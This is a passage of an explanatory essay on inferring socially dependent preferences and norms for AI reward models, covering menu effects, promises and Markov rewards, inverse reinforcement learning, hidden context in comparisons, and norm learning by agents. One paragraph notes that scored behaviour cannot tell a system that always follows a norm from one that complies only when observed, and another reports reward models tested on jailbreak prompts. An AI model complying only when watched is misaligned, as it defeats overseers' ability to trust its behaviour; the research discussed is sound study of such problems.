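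A stable ranking has trouble explaining this drop in giving. Someone who prefers giving a dollar to giving nothing should still give it when taking is allowed, unless she most prefers taking. It would be odd to like taking best, giving second best and leaving the money alone least. List compared different groups of people, so he didn't observe any individual choosing inconsistently, but that odd ranking would have to be very common to explain the difference between the groups. Simple selfishness doesn't explain it either, since many dictators took less than they could have.

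Nicholas Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator Game Giving*, also found that allowing people to take money could reverse their generosity. He suggested that people's evaluations of an option may depend on the other options, or that giving in these games may be an artefact of the experiment, since participants who can only give money away may guess that they are supposed to give some. The second explanation resembles the frog's legs example, because participants would be inferring from the menu what the experimenter expects. Under either explanation, a developer who estimated how much people care about others from games in which they can only give would predict too much generosity once people could also take.

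### Ranking only what the norm allows

One formal repair keeps the ranking but applies it only to permitted options. Bossert and Suzumura (2007), in *Social Norms and Rationality of Choice*, represent a norm as a list of pairs, each consisting of a menu and an option that the norm forbids on that menu. For the apples the list needs a single entry, ({x, y}, y), which forbids taking the apple when it is the only one. Crossing out the forbidden options on a menu S leaves the permitted set A(S). Someone's choices are "norm-conditionally rationalizable" if there is a relation R, read as "at least as good as", such that

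x is chosen from S exactly when x is in A(S) and x R y for every y in A(S).

With one apple in the basket, the guest is only permitted to take nothing, so her choice doesn't show whether she likes apples. With two apples, every option is permitted. Her choice then shows that she likes having an apple at least as much as having nothing, which no longer contradicts her choice in the one-apple case.

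This resembles Sen's idea of maximising within self-imposed limits, which Bossert and Suzumura credit as an important step. They add an exact test of whether a suitable relation exists. Choosing x counts as evidence that x is at least as good as y only if the norm permitted y at the time. If such evidence shows that a permitted option is at least as good as every other permitted option on a menu, the person must choose it from that menu, perhaps tied with others. So the theory can fail even when we know the norm. Suppose there is plenty of fruit and the norm forbids nothing. A guest fails the test by taking only an apple when offered apples and pears, but only a pear when plums are offered as well.

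In the cake example, the norm forbids taking the largest slice on any menu. Each pair therefore has only one permitted slice, so her choices between pairs give no evidence about her taste. Only the three-slice menu does, and it shows that she likes slice 2 at least as much as slice 1. The Bradley-Terry scores put slice 1 first because they count choices forced by the norm as evidence of taste.

Somebody still has to supply the list of forbidden options. Bossert and Suzumura deliberately require only that it leave at least one permitted option on each menu. An analyst could therefore make the theory fit any behaviour by forbidding everything on each menu except what the person chose. The norm also allows no exceptions. If the guest is diabetic and her blood sugar is dangerously low, she should take the last apple, so the list needs an exception for her.

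### Ranking properties instead of options

In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016), the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List try to describe what the guest sees in the options. In their theory, a person ranks bundles of properties. Some properties belong to the option itself, such as a slice's size. Others relate the option to its context, such as being the largest slice on the plate. Still others belong to the context alone, such as whether the basket contains any chocolate.

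A reasons structure describes a person in two parts. One lists the properties that matter to her in each context, and the other ranks bundles of those properties. In any context she chooses the option whose bundle ranks highest.

Call a slice "polite" if it isn't the largest on offer. Suppose the cake guest cares about politeness first and size second. Offered all three slices, she sees {size 3}, {size 2, polite} and {size 1, polite}, and takes slice 2. Offered slices 2 and 1, she sees {size 2} and {size 1, polite}, and takes slice 1. A single ranking of bundles gives all four of her choices. So does an ordinary reward function:

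r = size + 10 if the slice is polite

With slices 3, 2 and 1 on the plate, the scores are 3, 12 and 11, so slice 2 is chosen. With only slices 2 and 1, the scores are 2 and 11, so slice 1 is chosen. The earlier model failed because it gave each slice a fixed score, regardless of what else was on the plate. Because the bonus is finite, the new model also allows exceptions when the benefit of eating the largest slice is large enough to outweigh it.

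The theory also predicts what a guest will do with fruit that nobody has seen her choose. If she avoids taking the last apple and the last banana because it is impolite to take the last of anything, she will probably leave the last plum too, which a ranking of only apples and bananas can't predict.

Dietrich and List use their framework to separate two kinds of context-dependence that can look alike in the data. Their character Polite Pauline always cares about the same things, including politeness, but which choice is polite depends on what else is in the basket. For Chocoholic Coco, the basket changes what he cares about. He is indifferent between fruits until a chocolate-covered one appears, but then the smell makes him hungry and he picks one of the largest fruits available. Dietrich and List suggest that cases like Pauline's often reflect sophisticated reasoning and cases like Coco's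 often reflect limited rationality, though they don't treat this as a strict rule. An assistant shopping for them would have good reason to respect Pauline's manners, but less reason to treat the smell of chocolate as a guide to Coco's values.

### Calling it a different option

Many economists would say this machinery is unnecessary, because taking the last apple and taking an apple when another remains are different acts and should count as different options. The guest can then rank taking an apple when another remains first, taking nothing second, and taking the last apple third. A reward model that takes the whole prompt as input can make this distinction by itself if the prompt includes the number of apples.

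It is hard to know how much context to include in the description of an option. Dietrich and List show what happens if an analyst treats every combination of an option and a menu as a new option. "An apple from a basket of two" and "an apple from a basket of three" become different options. Each option then appears on only one menu, so nobody can choose it from one menu and reject it from another, and no choices could contradict the theory. The theory would fit even a guest who picked her fruit at random, and it couldn't be used to predict what she would take from the next basket.

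They acknowledge that their own theory has the same weakness if the analyst can use properties as specific as "being this apple in this basket". They argue that every theory of choice needs some outside assumption about which differences matter. In the classical theory, that assumption is implicit in the list of options.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome offers a rule for making the assumption. He argues that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. His example is Maurice, who is choosing a holiday. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But given a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly.

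Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, so his preferences form a circle. He can escape it by treating "staying at home after turning down mountaineering" as a separate outcome, ranked below mountaineering. Broome allows this only if turning down mountaineering gives Maurice a reason to think worse of staying at home. His preferences are therefore rational if avoiding cowardice is a good reason, but otherwise they are irrational even with the options relabelled.

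Broome's rule stops the theory from being empty, but it relies on a theory of reasons. We can't tell from Maurice's choices whether he is right to worry about cowardice. We can't even directly observe how he ranks the two ways of staying at home, since he could never be offered both at once. Broome calls such preferences non-practical. Similarly, a Bradley-Terry model is fitted to comparisons between responses to the same prompt, which don't directly show how responses to different prompts rank against each other.

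A machine learning researcher might answer that testing on new data solves the problem without any philosophy. A model that has learned about last pieces of fruit will do better on new baskets than one that treats every basket as unique. Training on human writing also teaches a language model a lot about which differences people usually care about. This is a strong answer to the charge of emptiness because it gives the theory a way to fail, but it doesn't do everything Broome's rule does. The model that best predicts Coco's choices will treat chocolate in the basket as important, just as the model that best predicts Pauline's will treat the number of apples as important. If the developer wants an assistant to respect Pauline's norm and discount the effect of the smell on Coco, someone has to judge which of the two is a reason. Hausman's all-things-considered rankings can record that judgement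 only after someone has made it.

### Promises and the past

The events leading up to a choice can matter as much as the available alternatives. Dietrich and List imagine a professor who votes for a university reform if the dean and president followed the proper procedures, and against it if they didn't. The reform and its consequences are the same in both cases. If the options are described only as "reform" and "no reform", no single ranking of them explains her votes.

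Promises have the same structure, and they are hard to represent with a common kind of reward function. Many reinforcement learning systems use a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, and judge a course of action by adding up the rewards at each step. Tan and colleagues pointed out that two inequalities are enough to show why promises are difficult for such rewards to represent.

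Suppose a man tells his friend on Monday whether he will help her move on Saturday, and on Saturday he either helps or watches football. If he said yes, helping should be better. If he said no, he is free to watch the match, and he would enjoy it more. Let r be the reward for what he does on Saturday, and suppose that Saturday's state contains no trace of Monday. The reward for Monday's answer is the same whatever he does later, so it cancels out of each comparison:

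- after yes: r(help) > r(football)
- after no: r(football) > r(help)

No numbers satisfy both, even if the designer changes how much the man enjoys football or how much he cares about his friend.

David Abel and colleagues studied this limitation in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They considered tasks specified as a set of acceptable policies (rules for what to do in each state), a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths an agent might take. For each kind, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. In one example, an agent on a grid may go in any direction as long as it always goes in the same one. Going north from one square is acceptable only if the agent also goes north from the others, so the squares can't be scored separately. For finite environments, they also gave algorithms that construct a suitable reward if one exists and report if none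 does.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Michael Bowling and colleagues, 2023) later made the limits more precise by specifying what must be true of someone's preferences over histories for a Markov reward to represent them. The preferences must satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility and a condition on time. Roughly, adding the same step before two possible futures may shrink the difference between them but must not reverse which one is better. The promise breaks this condition when its history contains only what the man says and does, because helping on Saturday ranks above football if he said yes on Monday but below it if he said no.

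Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2023) studied tasks that depend on what could happen, such as never entering a room from which the agent could quickly fall into danger. In a known building, a developer can work out which rooms those are and penalise entering them. But the same penalties may be wrong after a builder adds a door. Similarly, in the cake example, scores fitted to one set of menus failed on another.

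The man's promise is easy to represent if the state on Saturday records whether he promised on Monday to help. The reward can then be higher for helping than for football if he promised, and lower if he didn't. Some researchers give agents a small memory for this purpose, called a reward machine, which changes state when certain events happen. To represent a promise, the memory needs to record at least whether he made it, whether he kept it, and whether his friend released him from it.

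Recording the whole past would bring back the problem of emptiness. No two complete histories of a life are the same, so a reward that could differ for each one would fit any past behaviour without necessarily predicting anything about next Saturday. The designer therefore has to apply Broome's rule to the past as well as to menus, and decide which past events matter. The promise to the friend matters, but Monday's breakfast almost certainly doesn't.

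### What a language model can see

A chatbot's reward model takes the whole conversation as input, so if the user wrote ten messages ago that she had promised to keep a colleague's surgery secret, the promise is part of the current state. But she may have mentioned it in a different conversation last month, or never mentioned it at all. Without a record of the promise, an assistant can't take it into account, just as the reward based only on Saturday can't.

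People describing a quarrel usually report what happened, but they often leave out what else the other person could have done. Suppose a user writes that her brother divided £1,000 from their aunt, keeping £800 and giving her £200, and asks whether she is right to be angry. Her question resembles the 8/2 offer. If the aunt's instructions allowed him to split the money evenly, she has a strong complaint. If he could only have given her £200 or nothing, she may owe him some thanks. A reward model could learn to treat the two cases differently, provided the prompt includes the aunt's instructions.

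A rater's choice can also depend on which other responses she is shown. Suppose she suspects that the longest answer on any list is padded, so she avoids it and picks the longest of the rest, as the cake guest would. Given two answers, she picks the shorter, so a reward fitted to pairs will favour the shortest answers, even though she would choose the one of middle length from a list of three. An ordinary reward model can't represent her rule because it scores each response separately.

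Showing raters more responses at once doesn't necessarily help. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine responses at a time, but OpenAI split each ranking into pairs for training. Suppose the suspicious rater prefers a medium answer to a short one in a list of three, but prefers the short one when she sees only those two. The Bradley-Terry model can only treat this disagreement as noise. Some newer methods, such as Rémi Munos and colleagues' *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), train a model that takes both responses as input and predicts which one a person will prefer. Such a model can represent the effect of one response on the other, but its input still doesn't include a third.

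This probably matters little when raters are checking facts, since a wrong date is wrong regardless of the other answers. It is more likely to matter for tact, generosity or fairness, where people often judge an answer by what else its author could have written. In the inheritance case, the best response may be to ask whether the brother was free to split the money evenly. Raters will reward that question only if they notice that the right answer depends on whether he was.

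## Whether social reasons can be recovered from comparisons and behaviour

Suppose a developer watches the user keep her colleague's surgery secret for a month. The user may be doing so because she cares about him, respects the norm against repeating confidences, or fears being caught. Each motive would produce the same silence, so a reward function based on the wrong one would fit that month perfectly and go wrong only when circumstances changed.

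The table assumes that she has some small reason to tell, such as helping the manager with the spring schedule.

| What changes | She cares about him | She respects the norm | She fears being caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could ever find out that she told | Keeps it | Keeps it | Tells |
| Telling would do him good, but he still objects | Tells | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| The office starts sharing such news freely, though it would still hurt him | Keeps it | Tells | Tells |
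| He gives her permission | Tells | Tells | Tells |

Statisticians call this a problem of identification. Data identify a quantity if an unlimited amount of the same kind of data would leave only one possible value for it. Another year of silence wouldn't identify her motive, but one well-chosen change in the circumstances might. His permission wouldn't, because it leads to the same behaviour under all three motives.

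The norm's entry in the third row depends on whether the user sees it as a social norm or a moral one. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* draws on the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who holds that people follow a social norm only if others who matter to them follow it or approve of it. People often treat moral norms as unconditional. If the user sees confidentiality as a moral norm, she will stay silent even when the whole office gossips, and only the second row will distinguish her from someone who cares about him.

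The first row is hard to observe because somebody recorded all the behaviour in a dataset. A similar limit applies to training AI systems. *Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026) shows that scored behaviour cannot distinguish a system that always follows a norm from one that complies only when observed. Comparisons have an advantage here because a developer can write a prompt in which nobody will ever find out. But a rater who picks the discreet response is judging what an assistant should advise, which may differ from what she would do herself.

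### Any reward can fit any behaviour

The table also assumed that the user acts sensibly on her motive. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without that assumption. They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour π:

p(R) = π

The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. If the observer knows only the person's behaviour π, every reward function is possible, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces π regardless. The user's behaviour could therefore come from a sensible person who wants to keep the secret, or from someone who wants everyone to know it but always does the opposite of what she wants.

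Most people would reject the second story because it is absurdly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't rule it out. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. To turn the sensible story into the perverse one, a programmer only has to put a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward, which adds almost nothing to the program. Some useless explanations are probably even simpler than the true one. For example, a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else fits her behaviour without separating her values from her biases. (The argument is partly informal, since program length depends on the programming language.)

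Observing her in more situations doesn't solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which behaviour alone can't supply.

The choice of planner can determine which social reasons inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can recover. Someone might cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma out of concern for the other player, which would belong in the reward, or because of team reasoning, which would belong in the planner. An IRL program that assumes each person chooses individually and is Boltzmann-rational excludes team reasoning regardless of the data.

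In practice, people attribute motives to each other all the time and often agree on them. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that humans share normative assumptions. A reward model built from a language model has probably learned many of these assumptions, so the impossibility result is less alarming for RLHF than for IRL programs that start without them. But this also means that part of the model's account of this user comes from what other people have written about people like her.

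Skalse and Abate (2024) later worked out, in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which reward functions cannot be told apart under each of the standard planners, including Boltzmann rationality. They also derived how far a person's behaviour can depart from the assumed planner before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. They think no planner will ever describe humans without error, so the size of the tolerable error matters.

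Rachel Freedman and colleagues found in 2020 that a mistake about which options a person had can be catastrophic. This matters for someone who acts within limits, as Sen described. If the user never considered telling the manager, her silence is no evidence of how much she cares about the spring schedule. A program that assumes she weighed both options will infer that she cares very little about it.

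### Watching people who respond to each other

Many social reasons depend on what others are doing, so an observer needs to see what happens when others do something else. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a stag hunt in which the observer sees both hunters go after the stag. If this is an equilibrium, it gives one inequality for the first hunter:

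R(stag, stag) ≥ R(hare, stag)

The first word in each bracket is her own choice and the second is her partner's. The observation doesn't limit her rewards when her partner goes after a hare. One set of rewards that fits gives both hunters 2 if they both hunt the stag, 0 if only one does, and −1 if neither does. With these rewards, she should hunt the stag even if her partner goes after a hare, whereas in an ordinary stag hunt she should then switch to hares.

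The passenger at the back of an orderly queue presents the same difficulty. If an IRL program has data on her only from orderly days, it can't determine whether she would stay at the back while everyone else rushed the doors.

Freihaut and Ramponi propose modelling the players as randomising a little, which gives each game a single equilibrium and makes the frequency of each choice informative. Even then, the frequencies may not determine every payoff. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives conditions under which such behaviour determines the rewards, and a method for recovering the whole set of possible rewards when it doesn't. A developer could also learn more by watching the same person with partners of varying reliability, because the existing evidence doesn't show how she responds to an unreliable one.

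### When consent is missing from the data

With comparisons, the observer often doesn't see a fact that the rater saw. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studied this problem of hidden context. The missing information may be a fact about the situation, the rater's identity, or the standard she applied.

Suppose raters judge many versions of the confidence case. In 70% of them the colleague has consented, and telling the manager is better than silence by 1 point. In the other 30% he hasn't, and telling is worse by 4. The raters know which version they are judging because they read the earlier messages, but the developer cuts those messages from the training prompts. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry rule in each version, the pooled chance that a rater prefers telling is

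0.7 · σ(1) + 0.3 · σ(−4) ≈ 0.7 · 0.731 + 0.3 · 0.018 ≈ 0.517

The fitted reward therefore puts telling ahead by about 0.07 points. But the average value of telling is

0.7 · 1 − 0.3 · 4 = −0.5

so an assistant trained on this reward would slightly favour an action that does harm on average. The reason is that a rater can do no more than choose the other response, however bad she thinks telling would be. If telling without consent were worse by 40 points instead of 4, the pooled chance would still be about 0.512.

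Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example, in which a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This slightly benefits most users but does much greater harm to the students who need the grant.

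They also proved that if the developer compares every pair equally often, the scores fitted to pooled comparisons put the options in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is, in effect, the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. With two options, this is a majority vote.

With more options, the reward model's ranking can depend on which other responses the developer included. Add a response that advises the user to ask her colleague first, and suppose that raters make no mistakes. With consent, they rank telling first, asking second and silence third. Without it, they rank asking first, silence second and telling third. Telling wins 70% of its comparisons with each alternative. Asking wins 30% against telling and 100% against silence, an average of 65%, so the reward model puts telling first. Now suppose the developer adds a second version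 of silence with slightly different wording. Asking now wins an average of about 77% and telling still wins 70%, so the reward model puts asking first, although the raters' preferences haven't changed.

A better method of fitting the same comparisons wouldn't solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, comparisons with hidden context don't contain enough information to recover even the order of the options' average values. In the confidence case, for example, raters who make no mistakes prefer telling to silence 70% of the time whether the harm without consent is 4 points or 0.4, but the average value of telling is −0.5 with the larger harm and +0.58 with the smaller.

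Some hidden context is harmless. Comparisons have been shown to recover the right order under mild conditions if the hidden facts add the same kind of random noise to every option. A rater's tiredness might add noise of this kind. Consent doesn't, because it changes the value of telling but leaves the value of staying silent roughly the same.

### Putting the fact back

The obvious remedy is to put the colleague's answer back in the prompt, which removes the conflict. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis et al., 2024) studies a general version of this idea, in which the model judges responses in light of a written context. One example context is a profile of a user who likes precise, factual answers and has little interest in creativity or personal anecdotes. Such a profile helps with differences in taste, but the context also has to describe the other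 person, because the user's tastes have no bearing on whether her colleague has consented.

A rubric can serve a similar purpose, for example by stating that the answer should depend on the colleague's permission. But someone has to notice that permission matters before they can write this down, and the training cases still have to include both answers.

When the prompt doesn't mention permission, the best response may be to ask. If silence is worth 0, asking him and then doing what he says is worth

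0.7 · 1 + 0.3 · 0 − c = 0.7 − c

where c is the cost of bothering him. This is better than silence unless c is above 0.7, and much better than telling without asking. A reward model that has learned only a single pooled score for telling can't work this out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues developed another approach, distributional preference learning, for cases where nobody recorded the missing fact. It gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single number. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. In one version of the method, the visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% for the two combined, which indicated that something was missing.

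They then scored each response by the low end of its range, so a response had to look acceptable under nearly every hidden standard to score well. They tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the best cautious version. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

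In the confidence case, the cautious version would probably favour silence, which is sensible as long as nobody knows whether the colleague has consented. But it would do so for the wrong reason, which is that opinions about telling vary widely. The method does not learn that permission explains this variation, so it cannot change its answer when he gives permission.

### Inferring a norm from a whole group

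One way to tell a norm from a private motive is to watch many people whose private motives differ. If one woman walks around her neighbour's lawn, she may be protecting her shoes. If the postman in boots and the children in sandals also walk around it, a shared rule becomes a more likely explanation.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built artificial agents that reason this way. Each agent assumes that the others pursue their own rewards but may all be following a common set of norms. It works out how a reward-seeking agent would behave with and without each candidate norm, then updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

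P(norm | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | norm) · P(norm)

Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 5% chance that a norm forbids picking apples on other agents' land. It expects an agent to pass up such an apple nine times in ten if the norm exists and one time in ten otherwise. Its confidence that the norm exists rises to 32% after it sees one agent pass up an apple, 81% after two, and 97% after three.

In the experiment, a newcomer joined three experienced agents who ate apples, cleaned a river and followed five norms. The newcomer considered 68 possible norms, including the real five. It learned most of the real ones within 300 steps, while methods that learn norms by trial and error had needed millions of steps. But it reached only about 40% confidence in the rule that farmers must pay the cleaners. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, so the newcomer tended to infer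 that no such duty existed.

The newcomer also inferred norms that didn't exist. By the end it had found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it inferred were real. This amounts to roughly four real norms and nine extra ones, though some of the extras overlapped with real ones. One extra norm was a rule against moving when the river was more than 55% dirty. The agents kept the river cleaner than that, so the newcomer never saw anyone move in those conditions and wrongly concluded that the group forbade it.

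This approach has an advantage when circumstances change because the agent stores the norm separately from everyone's rewards, so the norm still applies if the farmers lose interest in apples. Because a norm is a yes-or-no test on an agent's whole history, it can also represent duties such as paying a cleaner within 30 steps. None of the experiments had the group deliberately repeal a norm, so it is less clear how well the agents would notice one being dropped. In a test with successive generations, a rule against taking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. But the agents forgot their positive duties even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because each newcomer had few chances to see anyone perform them.

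### Learning from punishment

Punishment gives more direct evidence of a norm, because it shows what the group objects to. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, treat learning to read a community's norms as a separate research programme from learning people's preferences. They include some arbitrary norms. For example, people enforce rules about what colour to wear to a funeral, even though these rules protect nobody from harm.

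Researchers call these "silly rules", and they may be useful to a group. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) showed in a formal model that groups with more silly rules get higher payoffs if the rules impose no burden. People rarely see anyone punish a serious offence, so silly rules give them more chances to check whether the group enforces its rules at all.

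Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a related idea in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), using artificial agents that collected berries. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one of the 24 types was poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, it got only 1 point from each berry, and this delay made it hard for the agents to find the cause. In one condition, eating the poisonous berry marked an agent as an offender. Anyone who punished an offender gained 15 points, and the offender lost 35. In another condition, eating a certain harmless berry also marked an agent as an offender, with the same points for punishment.

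With the extra taboo, agents learned to punish and obey faster and more reliably, and did better in the middle of training, apparently because they had more practice. But the environment marked the offenders, so agents never had to infer the rules, and they didn't need to learn why either berry was forbidden. If punishment stopped, an agent that had learned only to avoid punishment would probably start eating both berries, including the poisonous one. Such an agent resembles the user who keeps a secret because she is afraid of being caught.

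Current language models have more background knowledge, and two groups that include Hadfield have tested whether they can pick up unfamiliar norms. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a model into a simulated café, shop or similar place with 50 possible norms, such as a rule about which door to leave by. The model spent 200 steps trying to do its own errands, and a red cross appeared on any agent that broke the hidden norm. The model then had to complete new errands without breaking the norm, although the shortest route always broke it.

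Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of the trials, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 90.7% when it was told the norm, so most of its difficulty was in working out the norm. This is a good reason to write norms down when people can state them. The best human attempts at each norm averaged 88%, which leaves out the less successful participants.

What the models did learn transferred well. Claude Opus 5 still succeeded 51.3% of the time in layouts it had never seen. But the models learned mainly from their own punishments, less from other agents' punishments, and hardly at all from seeing others act without punishment. An office assistant that learned this way would have to offend many people to learn the office's norms. At one point GPT-5.6 Sol mistakenly inferred that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves break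 this rule without penalty, but revised the rule only after its own next punishment.

Li and colleagues trained a small model on some of the norms and tested it on others of the same type. Its success rate rose a little, from 0% to 13.7%. They kept each norm fixed throughout a trial, so the experiment tests whether a norm carries over to a new place, but not whether a model would notice that the community had changed a norm.

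In Wynn, Satija and colleagues' *Reading the Room* (2026), a newcomer answered exam questions alongside two other AI agents. The other agents shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages followed a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". They also had personal habits that nobody enforced. The newcomer, with a second model editing its messages, tended to copy these habits along with the norm, even when messages were limited to 200 words and one of the habits was opening with a sonnet. With the strongest editing model, both the newcomer's accuracy and its rate of following the norm fell by more than half.

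Li and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they added an irrelevant habit to eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered. The model never treated the habit as the norm, and its success rate stayed at 100% for six of the eight. The red crosses may explain part of the difference, because they show exactly who has done something wrong, whereas a refusal to answer doesn't show what caused it. Feedback in offices tends to be more like the refusal, because people go quiet or stop inviting someone to lunch, and she has to guess what she did.

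### Asking people for their reasons

A developer could avoid some of this guesswork by asking raters why they chose a response. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both responses politely say that they don't understand, and the rater prefers the longer one. She found the shorter one dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase the question in English. A developer who saw only her choice might guess that she likes detail.

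Bell and colleagues used a language model to turn reasons like this into general principles, grouped similar ones and summarised each group. They kept the principles that best predicted the raters' choices, then added others drawn from people's general statements about how AI should behave. The resulting constitution had ten principles. For comparison, they produced a second constitution by having a model guess the principles from the choices alone.

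Of 51 people who compared the two constitutions, 41 personally preferred the first and 10 the second. On moral grounding, 43 favoured the first and 2 the second, with 6 ties. These results don't show that the raters' reasons caused this preference, because half of the first constitution came from the general statements. Safety, ethics and fairness appear much more often in those statements than in the raters' reasons, and participants who cited those values all preferred the first constitution. Another 50 people, who judged the principles one at a time, had no significant preference for either set.

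The method could also lose the facts that a socially dependent reason most relies on. Suppose a rater writes that she preferred keeping a colleague's secret because he hadn't given permission to share it. The researchers instructed the model to leave out contextual details when summarising, so her reason might become "respect people's privacy". An assistant following this principle might keep the secret even after the colleague had asked the user to pass it on. The rater's original sentence was more useful because it showed that the answer depended on his permission.

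If the colleague refuses permission in every training case, scoring principles by how well they predict choices doesn't restore the condition, because the principle scores the same with or without it. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well. They think written reasons reduce this problem but don't remove it.

People's stated reasons may also be rationalisations. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked people to rate their agreement with moral statements, then used a trick questionnaire to reverse the meaning of some statements. Most participants missed at least one of the changes, and many argued for the opposite of their original answers. Similarly, a rater who picks the discreet response because it sounds warmer may sincerely say afterwards that she was thinking about consent.

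How much this matters depends on what the developer wants to learn. To predict her choices, the developer needs to know the reason that actually moved her. If the developer wants to learn how a good assistant should treat secrets, a reason she thought of after choosing may still be a good one, just as a judge's written opinion can be sound even if the judge decided by instinct.

If the aim is to predict her choices, the developer can test the reason she gives. If she says that permission decided it, the developer can show her the same two responses with the colleague's permission added and see whether she switches. Lambert estimates that each human comparison costs a dollar or more, so testing one fact is cheap, but testing every fact that every rater might mention is expensive.

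## Whose standpoint the training comparisons record

The user who asks whether to tell her manager about a colleague's surgery wants advice that works for her. The colleague has more at stake, but he isn't in the conversation and will probably never see either response. Whether his interests count in the training data depends on who compares the responses and what the developer asks them to judge.

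### Three questions a rater could be answering

A rater who chooses between response A (tell the manager) and response B (keep quiet) could be reporting any of these:

- which response she would like to receive herself
- which response would be better for this user
- which response better meets a standard, such as harmlessness

Someone who hates keeping secrets might like A. She might also think A is better for this user, whose manager would be grateful for the warning. But if she is asked which response is less likely to harm anybody, she should pick B, because harm to the colleague counts too.

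Tan and colleagues give a similar example, in which a developer asks people whether they would personally enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most may say yes, which is decent evidence that they would enjoy it but poor evidence about whether the model ought to generate such stories, because the question leaves out the writers.

OpenAI published its instructions to InstructGPT's raters in an appendix to *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022). Most of the instructions set standards for the outputs. For instance, a harmless output should cause no physical, psychological or social harm to people, which covers the colleague as well as the user. In the final evaluations, raters had to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness in most cases, but when they produced the training data, OpenAI had them put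 helpfulness to the user first. For borderline cases, it told raters to ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which is the first of the three questions.

Anthropic's early procedure mixed the questions in another way. Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how crowd workers chatted with a model and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In separate conversations, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, so a worker judging helpfulness was applying a standard to a conversation in which she was also the user.

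Tan and colleagues call most of these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments. Similarly, a dog show judge can rank two terriers without wanting to own either.

This supports the defenders of comparison data, because it means that a rater working alone can still judge on other people's behalf. It also supports the critics, because if raters are applying a standard, much of the moral content comes from whoever wrote the standard, and the comparisons only record how raters applied it. A developer who asks only about helpfulness to the user can collect many comparisons without learning what the colleague is owed.

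### When the user is the judge

Users get no detailed instructions on when to press a thumbs-up button. They press it when they like an answer, so they are mostly answering the first question.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct from social alignment. An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, even when this harms others. It is socially aligned if it pursues the broader goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a man runs a recommendation system that maximises engagement on a social network, and he keeps running it after learning that it makes politics more polarised. The system does what he wants, so it is directly aligned but not socially aligned. A chatbot trained on users' ratings could fail in the same way by serving its users while harming other people, since a user's colleague who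 is harmed by bad advice doesn't get to rate it.

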